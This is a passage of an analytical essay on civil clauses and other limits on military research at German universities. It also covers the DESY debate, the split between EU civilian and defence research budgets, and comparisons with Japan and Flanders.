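In Germany, where universities have no national body like Japan's Science Council, limits on military research come from civil clauses, which commit individual institutions to civilian or peaceful research. The first dates from 1946, when the Allied occupiers barred the new Technical University of Berlin from military research because its predecessor had worked on the V2 rocket. The second came in 1956 at the nuclear research centre in Karlsruhe, under pressure from Allies who did not want Germany to have nuclear weapons.

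More than 70 German universities and research institutions now have a civil clause, according to Altmann, Amaldi and colleagues (2025), in *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses at universities*. They write for the Science4Peace Forum, a group of scientists who want to keep the clauses. Germany has more than 400 institutions of higher education, so most have none. Universities usually adopted their clauses after long discussions between staff and students, and students at Frankfurt voted on theirs. The Academy of Media Arts Cologne adopted one in 2024.

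Some clauses are more binding than others, because some are part of the laws that regulate universities and others are voluntary declarations. Germany's constitution protects freedom of research, and a joint committee of the German Research Foundation and the national academy, the Leopoldina, has warned that some clauses may violate this freedom. A university that forbade a professor to take a defence contract might therefore lose in court. A vaguer commitment to peace would be legally safer but would probably prevent very little military research.

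The clauses also leave the military free to use civilian results, as Altmann and colleagues accept. Germany has other places for military research, notably the institutes of the Fraunhofer Society, which the defence ministry has partly funded since the mid-1950s. An engineer who wants to work on radar can take a job there. The clauses may therefore affect where Germans do military research more than how much they do.

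### Bavaria, DESY and the federal government

In 2024 Bavaria passed a law that pushes its universities to cooperate with the armed forces and bans civil clauses. Researchers could compare Bavarian universities with similar ones in other states before and after the law. But the ban would have affected only universities that had a civil clause or were about to adopt one, and the pressure to cooperate may turn out to matter more.

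The guiding principles of DESY, a large accelerator laboratory in Hamburg, commit it to peaceful, civilian research. In June 2024 its directors opened a discussion about whether this commitment was still appropriate, and opponents soon started a petition.

Alexander Glazov, a physicist at DESY, argues in the Science4Peace paper that military research would restrict access to the laboratory and deter foreign investors. Russia had paid for about 27% of the construction of the European XFEL, an X-ray laser that DESY operates. Glazov also worries that DESY, which is in the middle of a large city, could become a legitimate target in a war. Many of his colleagues chose fundamental physics because it was not military, and they would have to accept the change or leave.

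John Ellis, a physicist at King's College London, says military research at DESY could complicate its partnership with CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. CERN's founding convention forbids any concern with "work for military requirements". Ellis recalls a meeting that ended early after prospective partners said they worked on military lasers. CERN does work with some institutes that also do military research, provided that a fence separates the two groups. Ellis doubts that DESY wants a fence across its campus.

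The dispute was still open when Altmann and colleagues published in May 2025, but by then the federal government had taken the other side. The research ministry had declared in 2020 that it supported only civilian research, but in March 2024 it called for incentives for civilian and military researchers to work together. The coalition that took office in 2025 promised to remove obstacles to dual-use research and wants to give the armed forces easier access to universities and research institutes for several technologies, including AI and unmanned systems. The clauses outside Bavaria remain, but a university that keeps one may have to turn down a growing share of public money.

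### The European Union's separate budgets

The EU funds civilian and military research through separate programmes. Horizon Europe, its main research programme for 2021 to 2027, has a budget of about €95 billion, and the regulation behind it requires "an exclusive focus on civil applications". The European Defence Fund has about €8 billion over the same period for military research and development. Its 2026 programme has 31 topics, according to *EDF 2026* by EDF Partner Pool, a site that helps applicants find partners. One part of the programme deals with hypersonic weapons and another with medical countermeasures.

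The civilian rule applies to a project's purpose, so it doesn't exclude arms companies. Some Spanish universities have faced protests for joining EU-funded projects with firms such as Israel Aerospace Industries. The rule also doesn't stop a university from applying to both the Horizon and defence programmes. A computer vision group could use Horizon money to detect defects in bridges and defence money to detect tanks.

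In January 2024 the European Commission published a white paper on dual-use research. Its three options were to improve the existing arrangement, drop the exclusive civilian focus in parts of the next research programme, or create a new fund for dual-use work. The German Rectors' Conference, which represents universities, criticised the idea of moving civilian money to military purposes.

In March 2025 the European Commission announced that the European Innovation Council, the part of Horizon Europe that backs new technology companies, would invest in dual-use technologies. In July it proposed a much larger programme for 2028 to 2034 that would be open to dual-use research. The European Parliament and the member states must agree on the final rules. If those rules allow dual-use research, anyone studying EU research grants could no longer assume that a grant was for civilian work, and would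 have to read the project descriptions.

### The arguments for and against separation

Science4Peace's main argument is about openness. Military research often needs secrecy and security checks, which exclude foreign colleagues and delay publication. CERN has hosted teams from India and Pakistan, Iran and the United States, and Israel and Palestine, and Ellis says its civilian-only rule played a key role in this.

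I doubt that a ban on military research can protect international cooperation on its own. CERN kept its ban and still let its agreements with Russian and Belarusian institutes lapse in 2024. DESY, which also has civilian principles, barred its scientists from publishing with colleagues at Russian institutes after the invasion of Ukraine. Altmann and colleagues oppose these sanctions too, so their position is at least consistent, but governments and laboratories can end cooperation for political reasons whether or not anyone does military research.

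Their argument about money is stronger, and it resembles that of the British campaigners. They say military projects could displace work on climate change or poverty. They add that when a university gives up its clause, each researcher must decide alone whether to refuse military work, while grants and promotions increasingly reward those who accept it.

Governments that want to end the separation between civilian and military research mostly cite Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Germany's academy of engineering, acatech, proposed a larger role for science in security that year, but warned that too much assertiveness could damage the country's reputation as a peaceful nation. The German Research Foundation and the Leopoldina have since argued that academics share responsibility for protecting democracy. This is a serious argument, since a university in an occupied country would keep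 little academic freedom. It supports doing more military research, but not necessarily at universities. A country could do that research at dedicated institutes, as Glazov recommends.

The case for military research at universities depends on efficiency. In its 2024 report, the Commission of Experts for Research and Innovation, which advises the German government, recommended ending the strict separation of military and civilian research where appropriate, so that researchers on each side could benefit from the other's results. Keeping the programmes separate may mean paying twice for the same sensor. In Japan, Koizumi similarly says that nobody can clearly divide defence from civilian fields. Jürgen Scheffran of Hamburg University counters in the Science4Peace paper that military research has fewer civilian benefits than people have claimed, and that products designed for one use are rarely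 ideal for the other.

In *Dual-Use and Trustworthy?*, Thea Riebe, Stefka Schmid and Christian Reuter studied how much AI knowledge passes between civilian and defence research. They looked at citations between civilian and defence patents, which suggest that an invention in one field built on earlier work in the other, and found little sign of this in either the European or the German patent network. They also read project descriptions from a research institute that works in both fields. The military descriptions emphasised accuracy and robustness, while the civilian ones put more emphasis on human-centred values.

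Reformers can argue from this result that separating military and civilian research has kept useful ideas apart, and defenders of the separation can argue that military and civilian AI have different requirements. Patents are also a poor record of how AI spreads. A defence company might download a free image-recognition model and train it on pictures of tanks without ever citing a patent, so the true flow is probably larger.

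### What the limits did to research topics

The Japanese figures are good evidence that limits on military research affect whom academics work for, but much weaker evidence that they affect what academics study. Between 2018 and 2022 Japanese universities sent the defence ministry about 11 proposals a year, but their engineers still studied lasers, materials and robots with civilian money. When the limits weakened, the ministry received hundreds of proposals within two or three years, too quickly for many of the applicants to have changed fields. Most had probably already been doing research that the ministry wanted.

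If so, Japan still had plenty of research relevant to defence after decades of refusing military money. The refusal may have prevented the slower kind of influence seen in the United States, where laboratories, doctoral students and careers came to depend on one sponsor. Thirty awards a year, to 19 universities in 2026, can't yet have much effect of that kind.

Comparing whole countries won't reveal how much limits on military research affect what universities study. Japan and Germany limited military research because they had lost a war, and the same defeat left them with foreign occupiers, restrictions on their armed forces and American protection. They also built large car and machine-tool industries. A Japanese engineer who studied factory robots in 1985 might have done so because the Science Council opposed military research or because Toyota was hiring.

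Comparisons within a country avoid most of these problems. Japanese universities lifted their bans in different years, so researchers could follow engineers at Shinshu from 2020 and compare them with engineers at a university that still has a ban. In Belgium, Flanders effectively barred government money for military research at civilian institutions from the 1990s, while French-speaking Wallonia, home to large arms makers, supports such research. In 2018 Flanders began to allow such funding, provided that the work did not help to develop offensive weapons. Researchers could compare Flemish engineers who published both before and after 2018 with Walloon engineers to see whether the new money changed what the Flemish engineers studied.
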